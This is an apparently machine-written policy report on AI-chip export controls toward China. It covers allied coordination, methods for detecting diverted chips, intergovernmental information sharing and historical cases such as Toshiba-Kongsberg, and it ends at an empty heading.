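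The defence bill would only partly remove the inconsistency that allies complain about. It includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. But Washington still allows H200 sales case by case (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing had already objected to the package in July (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

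### The dispute between Japan and South Korea

Allies also have reason to be wary of one another. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour during the Second World War. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Japanese suppliers had previously shipped these materials under bulk licences. METI said that trust had broken down and that South Korea's export controls were inadequate.

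South Korea called the measures retaliation for the court ruling. After Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations that August, South Korea removed Japan from its own list, complained to the World Trade Organization, and came close to ending an agreement on sharing military intelligence. The timing supports the Korean account, but Japan's complaint had some basis, because South Korea's Foreign Trade Act did not name conventional weapons in its catch-all controls until the following year.

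Companies adapted quickly. Some Japanese suppliers moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, as the World Bank found, and Samsung reportedly bought photoresist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium. The South Korean government paid for research into domestic substitutes. Japan had required licences without banning the exports, but the uncertainty was enough to make customers seek other sources. That experience makes it harder for a government to persuade Korean companies to depend on Japanese licensing decisions for the sake of a common China policy.

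One remedy is for officials to examine each other's systems and agree in advance what counts as a weakness. Japanese and South Korean officials did this in March 2023, and METI cited improvements on the Korean side when it lifted the restrictions. But the two countries' leaders were settling the forced-labour dispute that month, so the technical review may have followed the political decision. A stronger safeguard would require notice and consultation before either country changed the other's status.

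### Larger changes to the system

Tan cites the Cold War's CoCom as a precedent for closer cooperation. A new regime of supplier states could exclude Russia and, unlike the present parallel lists, coordinate licensing decisions. Members might have to consult the others before approving a sale that one of them had refused. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, already has a similar rule. Such a rule would reduce backfilling, because Japan would have to consult the Netherlands before letting a Japanese company supply a buyer the Dutch had refused.

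Most of CoCom's members traded little with the Soviet Union, whereas China is a leading customer of ASML and Tokyo Electron. The military threat CoCom's members shared was also much clearer. Even so, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg helped the Soviet Union obtain equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of a modern regime would have to agree on whether to slow China's commercial AI industry or only its armed forces, and the three jurisdictions' catch-all laws are still aimed at military uses.

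A common EU licensing authority, or binding consultation on sensitive sales, would stop buyers from seeking out the most permissive member state. China would also find it harder to punish the Netherlands alone, because the decision would belong to the whole EU. But member states would give up national control over security decisions, and France and others defended that control even when the EU joined the non-binding Pax Silica. A central authority would also need staff who understand chipmaking, and the Dutch government has more of this knowledge than most.

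Another option is to copy the reach of American law. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its rules with the Foreign Direct Product Rule under a trade agreement with the United States, to stop Taiwan from becoming a route for smuggled chips and AI servers. If the EU, Japan and South Korea did the same, their customs officers could stop a shipment for lacking an American-style authorisation.

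Alignment with American rules would close several gaps at once, but it would also mean adopting future American changes, including relaxations. The EU has long objected to American laws that apply abroad, and since 1996 an EU statute has forbidden European companies to comply with some of them, such as those on trade with Cuba. Taiwan depends so heavily on the United States for its defence that its choice about alignment is a poor guide to what the EU would accept.

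The three could instead write product rules of their own. If the Netherlands claimed jurisdiction over chips made with Dutch EUV machines, its rule would cover the H200, and Nvidia would need Dutch permission to sell one to China. A Japanese rule based on photoresists could cover nearly as many chips. Such rules would give allies a say in decisions that Washington now makes alone. The United States would almost certainly resist, and exporters might need three or four licences for one chip, but allies could use the threat of such rules in negotiations over consultation rights.

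### The case for looser controls

Some critics think the three should not converge on stricter rules. CSIS argues that sales give the seller leverage, because Chinese factories that rely on foreign machines would be hurt by losing access to them. Each new restriction gives those factories another reason to buy Chinese equipment and leaves ASML less money to spend on staying ahead. On this view, the United States and its allies are using up their influence for a temporary delay.

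Tighter controls could also make AI development more expensive outside China. CSIS reports that memory prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 because data centres were buying so much. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC add to world supply. If ASML could no longer service their machines, they could produce less and prices could rise further for companies everywhere, including the American cloud providers that the controls are supposed to help.

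Chatham House questions whether chips are still the right thing to control. It points out that better algorithms can get more from the same hardware, and that DeepSeek built highly competitive models despite limited access to advanced chips. Smaller models also do much of the useful work in an economy. If a country can benefit from AI without the best processors, allied companies may be giving up large, certain revenues for a small, uncertain gain in security.

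The leverage argument is persuasive only if a government is prepared to withhold something later. New machines give the seller little leverage once they are delivered, but customers need spare parts and servicing for years. This supports selling some older machines while keeping control over their maintenance. The MATCH Act's restrictions on servicing would use up that leverage, although waiting gives Chinese factories time to learn to do the repairs themselves. The memory argument also has a drawback, since more working memory from CXMT could mean more high-bandwidth memory for Chinese AI chip designers.

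Chips still matter as algorithms improve, because a developer with more processors can use the same algorithms on a larger scale. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It also describes widespread smuggling, which weakens the controls but suggests that Chinese buyers still find the restricted chips worth the extra cost and risk.

Chatham House proposes keeping export controls and adding limits based on the computing power needed to train powerful models, checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what those users can do with them. A company would find it harder to evade all of these than to smuggle a server. But if each country adopted its own version, customers could move to the country with the loosest rules. The EU, Japan and South Korea would also need new legal powers to control access through the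 cloud.

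## How are diverted AI chips detected, and who has the means?

Diverted AI chips are usually first sold in a way that looks lawful, so authorities have to find out later where the chips are, who controls them and how they are being used. The United States and American companies have most of the technical means to do this. Customs and licensing officials in the EU, Japan and South Korea have records of goods crossing their own borders, which the Americans often lack.

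### Ten methods and their ratings

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten methods that they think could be in use within about a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters or independent auditors could carry them out, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

| Method | What it can show | Effectiveness | Access needed |
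|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Whether goods moved as declared | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Which chips are in view of installed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough | Which chips staff can show an auditor on request | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Whether an owner can produce a particular chip quickly | High | Relatively invasive |
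| Signal delay | How far a running chip can be from a known server | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter buyer checks | Hidden owners and links to restricted companies | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of buyer checks | Whether the exporter did its checks properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparison of declared use with the buyer's business | Orders that make no sense for the buyer | Low | Not invasive |
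| Audits of cloud providers | How much computing power each customer received | Medium | Relatively invasive |

To rate each method's effectiveness, Avellar and Grunewald considered three kinds of opponent: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies buying through shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden users. A method scores "high" if all three would find it difficult to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" if a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone.

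The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. They class signal delay and random returns as novel, so the high scores for these two are predictions. On-site inspection has been used for longer, but it has sometimes failed.

### Documents and buyer checks

An auditor can take a random sample of chips and follow each one through the paperwork, from the export licence and invoice to the air waybill and warehouse receipt. A server that left Taiwan but never appears in the buyer's intake records needs an explanation. The check needs little access, but smugglers can forge documents, and the trail is often long. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell, and a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world.

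American export filings cover only part of this trade. Exporters in the United States file shipment details electronically, and BIS can consult them, but a server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia normally has no US filing. If the server later passes through Frankfurt or Incheon, German or Korean customs may have a record that BIS does not. Published trade statistics are of limited help because their categories generally combine AI servers with other computers.

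To check a buyer before a sale, the exporter collects the names of the customer's owners and directors, the address where the chips will run and their intended use, and compares the names with American restriction lists. Screening software can search company filings for hidden links, but a newly registered shell company may have few records to search.

Buyer checks are also useless if the seller is involved in the scheme. In November 2025, the US Justice Department charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, allegedly using a Florida company called Janford Realtor that had never dealt in property. Comparing the order with the company's supposed business should have raised questions, but prosecutors also accused the owner of an Alabama company of supplying the chips as part of the conspiracy.

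American law gives honest sellers a reason to check for diversion. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew it planned to divert the chips, but BIS says that warning signs create a duty to ask and that companies must not avoid learning the answer.

### Inspections and returned chips

An inspector at a data centre compares the serial numbers on a sample of chips with a list of what should be there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often has no good list, because its licence files and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not which ones it still has. BIS requires regular inventory reports only from data centres in a special approval programme.

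Inspectors can detect large-scale diversion by checking a small random sample of chips. If an operator has secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips and an inspector asks to see 20 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 is missing is about 88%. If the operator has sold only 10, the chance falls to about 18%.

Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. According to a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment works and look for signs of label tampering. A stronger test is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with its built-in secret key.

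Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than visiting it but is easier to fake, because an operator could replace the live feed with an AI-generated one. Auditors can make this harder by using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage, or by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions.

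Under a system of random return requests, BIS would name a chip by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. This would add little work for operators, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. However, BIS would first have to build a registry of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

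All these checks start from a known address. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. Inspectors in Osaka can likewise find that chips are missing, but not where they went.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

To locate a chip by signal delay, a reference server at a known location sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time gives the maximum distance it can be from the server.

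Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

Whether this rules out China depends on where the server is. The distances below are measured in a straight line to the nearest point in mainland China.

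| Reference server | Nearest point in China | Fastest possible reply from there | Does a 10-millisecond reply rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | About 1,080 km, near Hunchun | 10.8 milliseconds | Yes, narrowly |
| Osaka | About 960 km, near Hunchun | 9.6 milliseconds | No, narrowly |
| Seoul | About 350 km, near the mouth of the Yalu River | 3.5 milliseconds | No |
| Frankfurt | About 5,100 km, in western Xinjiang | 51 milliseconds | Yes, easily |

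Beijing and Shanghai are both within 1,000 km of Seoul, so the 10-millisecond limit could not rule out either city. A limit of 3 milliseconds would, because it puts the chip within 300 km of the server. A data centre in Seoul could easily meet that limit, but one in Busan, about 325 km away, could not, so South Korea would need reference servers in several cities. Even then, a chip that met the limit could be in North Korea, much of which is within 300 km of Seoul.

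Cables do not run straight and network equipment delays signals, so a chip is usually much closer than the calculated distance. A slow reply therefore does not show that a chip is in China, because the chip could be in Tokyo on a poor connection.

A smuggler can use this uncertainty by delaying the replies, which makes the test inconclusive but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Tokyo. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a smuggler could use unusually fast private links or take control of a reference server. Light in air, or in the newest hollow fibres, travels nearly 300 km per millisecond. A chip with such a link could answer a server in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 km away, a range that includes parts of north-eastern China.

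The method works only while a chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot locate chips in a lorry, a warehouse or a data centre cut off from the internet. A chip's failure to respond may justify an inspection if a registry shows that it should be in use, but by then the chip could have been in China for weeks. The method also cannot identify who is using the chip, so an H200 in Osaka passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

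Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that a network of reference servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. They suggest using signal delay for continuous checks, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This order makes sense because the cheap test covers many chips and inspectors can concentrate on the suspicious ones.

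### Audits of cloud providers

When chips are rented, the useful evidence is in the cloud provider's records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), cloud companies already record the type of chip, each customer's hours of use, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. An auditor can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of chips, the running time and the share of capacity in use. For 2,000 H200s running for 30 days at 40% of peak speed, the total is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

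The American data-centre rule of November 2026 uses a different measure, the total processing performance available to Chinese-owned customers at a site. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know how many chips of each type are reserved for each customer, and who ultimately owns that customer. The billing system should have a record of the chips, but an intermediary may conceal the owner. A customer can also rent from several providers, none of which sees the total. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

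The auditor may also want to know what the chips are doing, for example when an operator relies on the exemption for recommender systems. Ansari cites software that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. It achieved this under cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

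Electricity use is a cruder way to detect diverted chips. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. It takes roughly 760 H200s to reach the new American limit, and together they can draw about 530 kilowatts, excluding the rest of their servers. An unexplained load of that size might stand out in a warehouse but not in a large data centre. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from weather modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

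### Trackers, tip-offs and intelligence

Investigators can also track the goods themselves. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips they thought were at high risk of going to China. Its sources described trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, some in the packaging and some inside the servers.

The report relied on anonymous sources and did not establish how many shipments carried trackers. If it is right, trackers cover chips in transit or storage, which signal delay cannot locate. Resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly checked diverted shipments for trackers.

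An informant, such as an employee who knows that a declared customer is false, can expose diversion even when the invoices look correct. Singapore's law minister said that an anonymous tip-off started the investigation that led to charges against three men in February 2025. The case concerned servers, probably containing Nvidia chips, that had been sent on to Malaysia.

Intercepted messages and spies can reveal the final buyer before the goods move. Avellar and Grunewald do not evaluate these sources, which are hard to assess from outside because agencies rarely disclose their successes or mistakes. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that US officials have accused a former executive of Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company, of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, which outsiders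 cannot judge without seeing the evidence.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already uses a version of the delay method. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it was expanding its export-control compliance programmes. It now requires neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The company also plans a team for national security and global intelligence.

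The software uses server data and response delays to check whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a small share of the total, since Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year. Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

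The requirement applies to neoclouds in Frankfurt, Osaka and Seoul without any action by their governments. It gives Nvidia the best continuous view of chips in those cities, and Nvidia can punish an uncooperative customer by refusing further sales. But Nvidia earns money from these customers, so it has some reason not to investigate them closely. A broker who buys servers only to resell them may never install the software.

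### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require companies to track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The requirement would therefore apply to a server that one German company sells to another, if American law covers the chips. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) says the mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A signed attestation would provide a very different level of assurance from a location check based on signal delay.

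*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill mentions "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because an operator who knows when the inspector is coming has time to borrow chips or set up replicas.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Researchers had already built a basic tracking system for the H100, and Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds makes it hard to argue that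 the technology does not work.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House's annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, as AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms. The text came out on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. The act was not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the March version.

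### Who holds which means

| Holder | What it has | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licence files, American export filings, officers abroad, power to penalise foreign firms | Few staff abroad; needs local cooperation for inspections |
| Nvidia and server makers | Serial numbers, sales records, Nvidia's location data | Lose sight of chips after resale; commercial interest in sales |
| EU licensing and customs authorities | Licence files, export declarations, power to stop goods | Split among 27 member states; no record of most domestic sales |
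| Japan's METI and customs | Licence files, export declarations, inspections of exporters | Little information about rentals or resale inside Japan |
| South Korea's trade ministry, customs and KOSTI | Licence files, export declarations, technical classification | KOSTI advises but does not license; little information about rentals |
| Data-centre operators | Customer names, billing records, use of each chip | May not know the real customer, or may be part of the scheme |

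BIS has the widest legal reach but is a small organisation. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the roughly $191 million it received for 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would leave it short of resources. In 2023 a single BIS export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia, according to an earlier paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist. A network of reference servers would cost up to an estimated $12.5 million a year, less than 3% of the requested budget.

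In the EU, the 2025 control-list entry for AI chips has improved the records, because exporters declare the buyer and use to the national authority in each licence application. Exporters must keep their own records for at least five years. Customs officers can hold a suspicious shipment for up to 10 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases, while the licensing authority investigates.

METI receives similar information through Japanese licence applications and can inspect exporters' premises. Japanese customs officers check for a licence before goods leave. Licence records would help trace an H200 sent from Osaka to Singapore, but not one that a dealer labels as an ordinary server and exports without applying for a licence. An officer would have to open the box or have some reason to suspect the dealer to catch that shipment.

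In South Korea, customs officers inspect cargo and investigate illegal exports. If they find an unlabelled circuit board, they may need KOSTI, the advisory agency, to work out whether its processor meets the control threshold.

None of these public bodies in the EU, Japan or South Korea controls the secret keys in Nvidia's chips or runs the company's location software. They could require data centres to report serial numbers or set up their own reference servers, but the servers would work only if Nvidia's chips responded to them.

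### The cargo project in Panama

The State Department's cargo-verification project could add information about chips in transit from factory to data centre. The proposed system, which Bureaucracy Times calls the Silicon Highway, would verify shipments cryptographically and help inspectors focus on cargo with inconsistent documents.

The project is still at the funding stage. The department invited proposals on 12 August 2026 and closed applications eight days later. It expected to make up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. The department told applicants the money would cover the Panama pilot and possible expansion to other countries.

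Panama is a useful place to test the handling of sea cargo, but the project would help more with AI chips at airports such as Incheon, Narita or Frankfurt. AI servers are valuable enough to travel by air, and the known smuggling routes to China run mainly through Asia. Even at those airports, the project would miss a server whose papers are false but consistent.

### How many chips are diverted?

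Grunewald and Fist's widely cited estimate, from a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. No authority counts chips after export, so researchers have to work from court cases, press reports and prices on the Chinese resale market.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. At $30,000 to $60,000 each, that would be about 17,000 to 33,000 chips. Over a year, the same rate would give roughly 70,000 to 130,000, which is within the range estimated for 2024. Both estimates predate the case-by-case licensing of H200s for China and Nvidia's compulsory location checks.

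The cases in Singapore and Florida both involved South-East Asia, and BIS put four countries there on its November 2026 list of places with a higher risk of diversion. Neither case involved a route through the EU, Japan or South Korea. Smugglers may prefer South-East Asia because it has many resellers and fast-growing data centres. But the EU and Japan listed AI chips only in 2025, so their authorities have had little time to build cases, and authorities that seldom look for diverted chips are unlikely to find many.

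## What do governments already share, and what limits it?

Governments routinely tell one another which export licences they have refused, and their customs services answer each other's questions about shipments. The EU has a detailed system for sharing refusals, but it serves EU members. The wider Wassenaar system barely covers AI chips. Governments share intelligence about diversion separately, when they choose to.

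### Routine exchanges

| Exchange | What governments pass on | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar refusals, ordinary dual-use items | Item, destination country, number of refusals, quantity and reason | All participating states | Twice a year, as totals |
| Wassenaar refusals, sensitive items | Also the names and addresses of buyers and intermediaries, and the stated use | All participating states | Within 30 days if possible, 60 at most |
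| EU refusals | The decision and relevant details | Other member states and the Commission | No fixed number of days; two weeks under the Russia sanctions |
| EU consultation on a similar export | Details of the proposed sale | The state that refused the earlier one | Reply due in 10 working days, with a possible extension of up to 30 |
| Customs assistance | Shipment records and signs of a breach | The partner's customs service | On request or voluntarily, with no common deadline |
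| End-use checks | The buyer and the goods to be inspected | The host government | Before or after shipment |

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set out different rules for notices about ordinary and sensitive items. Japan's METI could learn from a notice about an ordinary item that Germany had refused three licences for China, but not which companies wanted the goods. For sensitive items, a state must also tell the others if it approves a sale essentially identical to one that another state refused in the previous three years. It can do this up to 60 days after the approval, which may be too late for the state that refused the earlier sale to object.

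Wassenaar reporting duties apply only to items on the Wassenaar list. The list includes EUV lithography machines, but not the AI-chip entries that the EU, Japan and South Korea adopted outside the forum. Germany therefore has no Wassenaar duty to report refusing to let a trader send H200s to China. It could volunteer the information, but Russia also takes part in the exchange, which is a good reason to use another channel.

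The EU's rules are stricter. Suppose the Netherlands has refused to let a company send H200s to a trader in Singapore, and a German company then applies to sell the same trader similar chips. Under the dual-use regulation (European Union, 2021), Germany's licensing authority, BAFA, must check other member states' valid refusals before deciding. If it finds a match, it must consult the Dutch, who have 10 working days to say whether they consider the two sales essentially identical. If they don't answer, BAFA can treat the sales as different. BAFA may approve the sale even if the Dutch say the two are essentially identical, but it must then explain its decision to every member state and the Commission.

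The rule also covers unlisted goods that an authority has stopped under the catch-all. A refusal stays valid until the state that issued it revokes it, and that state must review it every three years. The weak point is the definition of an identical transaction, which requires the same end user or consignee. A smuggler who registers a new shell company after each refusal would avoid a match, although an official might still recognise an address or a director's name.

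Member states send these notices through a secure database, the Dual-Use e-System. They reported 813 refusals in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), and 487 in 2024. A related licensing tool has been able to exchange data with national customs systems since December 2022, though only some states use it. The regulation also lets authorities share the names of suspicious buyers and the routes they use, but doesn't require it. Statistics are shared much more slowly than refusals. The Commission published the 2024 figures in June 2026, and Yang reports in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input* (2026) that the Commission wants better and timelier data from member states.

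The United Kingdom is outside the EU but already has access to the refusals because it applies the EU regulation in Northern Ireland. The European Commission built a separate secure tool that lets British officials look up matching refusals and consult the state concerned, according to its *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). The EU and Norway also discussed information on refusals in 2022. Neither report mentions similar access for Japan or South Korea. Article 29 of the regulation encourages reciprocal exchanges of information with countries outside the EU, so the Commission and member states could at least begin talks about such access.

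The G7 has nothing comparable. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, describes the G7's coordination as reactive and ad hoc, and proposes that members share licence data.

The EU has had a customs cooperation agreement with South Korea since 1997 and one with Japan since 2008, and Japan and South Korea have one with each other. If Korean customs officers at Incheon suspect that a crate from Frankfurt declared as ordinary computers contains H200s, they can ask German customs for the export declaration. The agreements cover export restrictions that customs officers enforce, but a partner can refuse to help if doing so would harm its security or reveal a trade secret. The agreements do not give access to the files of licensing authorities such as BAFA and METI.

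End-use checks are visits to a buyer before the exporting country grants a licence or after the goods arrive. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the largest programme and has stationed an officer in Frankfurt. BIS normally needs the host government's consent, and local officials may join the visit. The host government learns which buyer BIS is checking but has no automatic right to the findings. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can restrict a buyer's access to American goods if the buyer's government prevents a check for 60 days, and can put the buyer on the Entity List after another 60 days.

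EU authorities can also carry out inspections, but only within the EU. If BAFA doubts a buyer in Malaysia, it has to rely on German diplomats, the Malaysian government or an ally to check.

### The Toshiba Machine case

In 1981 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union eight large computer-controlled milling machines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied computers and software for them. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), both companies got their governments' approval by understating what the equipment could do. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that Toshiba Machine later admitted disguising machines with five and nine axes of movement as two-axis models, which the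 Cold War export-control group CoCom allowed.

King's College London gives two accounts of how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that had put the Soviet buyers in touch with Toshiba Machine, tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported the sale to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. Both may be true. Timewell's *Export control violation case studies* dates an insider's disclosure to December 1985, which would fit when American intelligence on the machines began to arrive.

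*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article a CIA officer wrote for the agency's journal, describes what happened next. The agency has withheld the officer's name.

| Date | What the United States passed on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1986 | A diplomatic protest to Japan, based on the first intelligence | Japan denied the allegations |
| December 1986 | Fuller intelligence, from a Defense Department under secretary | Japan rejected it, using information from Toshiba |
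| January 1987 | Evidence against both companies, at a CoCom meeting in Paris | Norway began a serious investigation in February or March; Japan denied involvement again |
| April 1987 | No new evidence, but reports appeared in the American press | Japan opened an investigation |
| May to July 1987 | Both houses of Congress voted for sanctions | Japan admitted the violations and revised its procedures |

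Japan therefore took roughly a year to investigate after the first warning. The delay came after Tokyo had received the intelligence, when it asked the company under suspicion about it and accepted the answer. CoCom could not investigate in Japan's place. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a voluntary arrangement with about a dozen permanent staff and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000.

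The allies did not help one another much either. Norwegian investigators suspected companies in France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain of similar sales. Only West Germany's government responded to Norway's requests for cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

In a second round, in August 1987, American agencies found what the CIA officer calls strong but not conclusive evidence that the parent company had supplied microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan promised a full investigation and soon reported that it had found no wrongdoing. The officer concluded that intelligence agencies will often know about a violation without being able to prove it in court. An ally that receives such evidence must decide whether to act on it without being able to show it to a judge, or even to the company.

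The first case changed Japan's system. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the trade ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons, but the ministry kept enforcing CoCom's rules and exporters rarely objected. Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied the reforms, reports that the 1987 amendments made international peace and security a legal ground for refusing a licence. That ground is still in Article 48 and underlies Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking machines.

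Japan also increased its export-licensing staff from 40 to 103 within about a year, raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, and made attempted violations a crime. Its trade and foreign ministries gained formal authority to exchange views on strategic exports for the first time. Two Japanese licence examiners went to the US Commerce Department to learn its methods. Norway planned a new law at the same time. In September 1987, the White House said the sales had shown "the inadequacy of existing national laws and procedures" (Reagan Library, 1987).

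The ministry had already claimed the right to block the sales, but it lacked the staff, and perhaps the will, to question a large exporter. More legal power alone would therefore not have exposed them. CSIS similarly argues that allies' enforcement capacity and willingness to act matter as well as their legal powers in today's chip controls.

### The 2019 lithography briefing

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had then spent months trying to stop the sale. When Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, visited the White House in July 2019, they gave his delegation an intelligence report on what might happen if China obtained the technology. The licence had just expired, and the Dutch government soon decided not to renew it.

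The account comes from anonymous sources and the intelligence report remains secret, so outsiders cannot separate the report's effect from that of the lobbying around it, in which the American secretary of state took part. The Dutch may have used the intelligence to justify a decision they had made for the sake of the alliance.

The briefing was also easier to act on than the warnings about Toshiba. EUV machines already needed a licence, so the Netherlands did not have to change its law. The intelligence concerned a future risk, so the Dutch did not have to prosecute a company or prove in court that anyone had broken the law. Evidence of diversion is harder to act on, because officials usually have to trace goods that have already left and show that the seller knew where they were going.

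### Parts found in Russian weapons

Since 2022 Ukrainian investigators have taken apart Russian missiles and drones and recorded the foreign components inside. The European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States used such findings to draw up a shared list of Common High Priority Items. The February 2024 version contains 50 customs codes, with integrated circuits in the top tier. South Korea belongs to the coalition of 39 governments that adopted similar export controls against Russia, but it did not help write the list.

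The EU extended its restrictions on advanced technology during 2024 partly because of information from the battlefield, according to the European Commission. Since March 2024, EU exporters selling listed goods outside the EU have also had to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts, except in sales to close partners, including Japan and South Korea. Member states must tell one another within two weeks when they refuse a licence under the sanctions, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 6a* (2023). The EU added a section to its database for these notices in March 2022.

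This exchange was easier than most because Ukraine wants to publish the evidence, and any government can inspect a circuit board from a missile and read the manufacturer's markings. Sharing a list of customs codes also exposes no informants or company secrets. Governments have no wreckage to inspect when an H200 is in a Chinese data centre, so evidence that it is there is more likely to come from a source that somebody wants to protect, such as an employee, an intercepted message or Nvidia's location data.

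The governments also agreed on the aim of weakening Russia's army during its war in Ukraine. They have no such agreement about China's commercial AI companies, so a similar list for AI chips would need a political decision as well as evidence. Customs codes would also be too broad to single out AI servers.

### What the law keeps confidential

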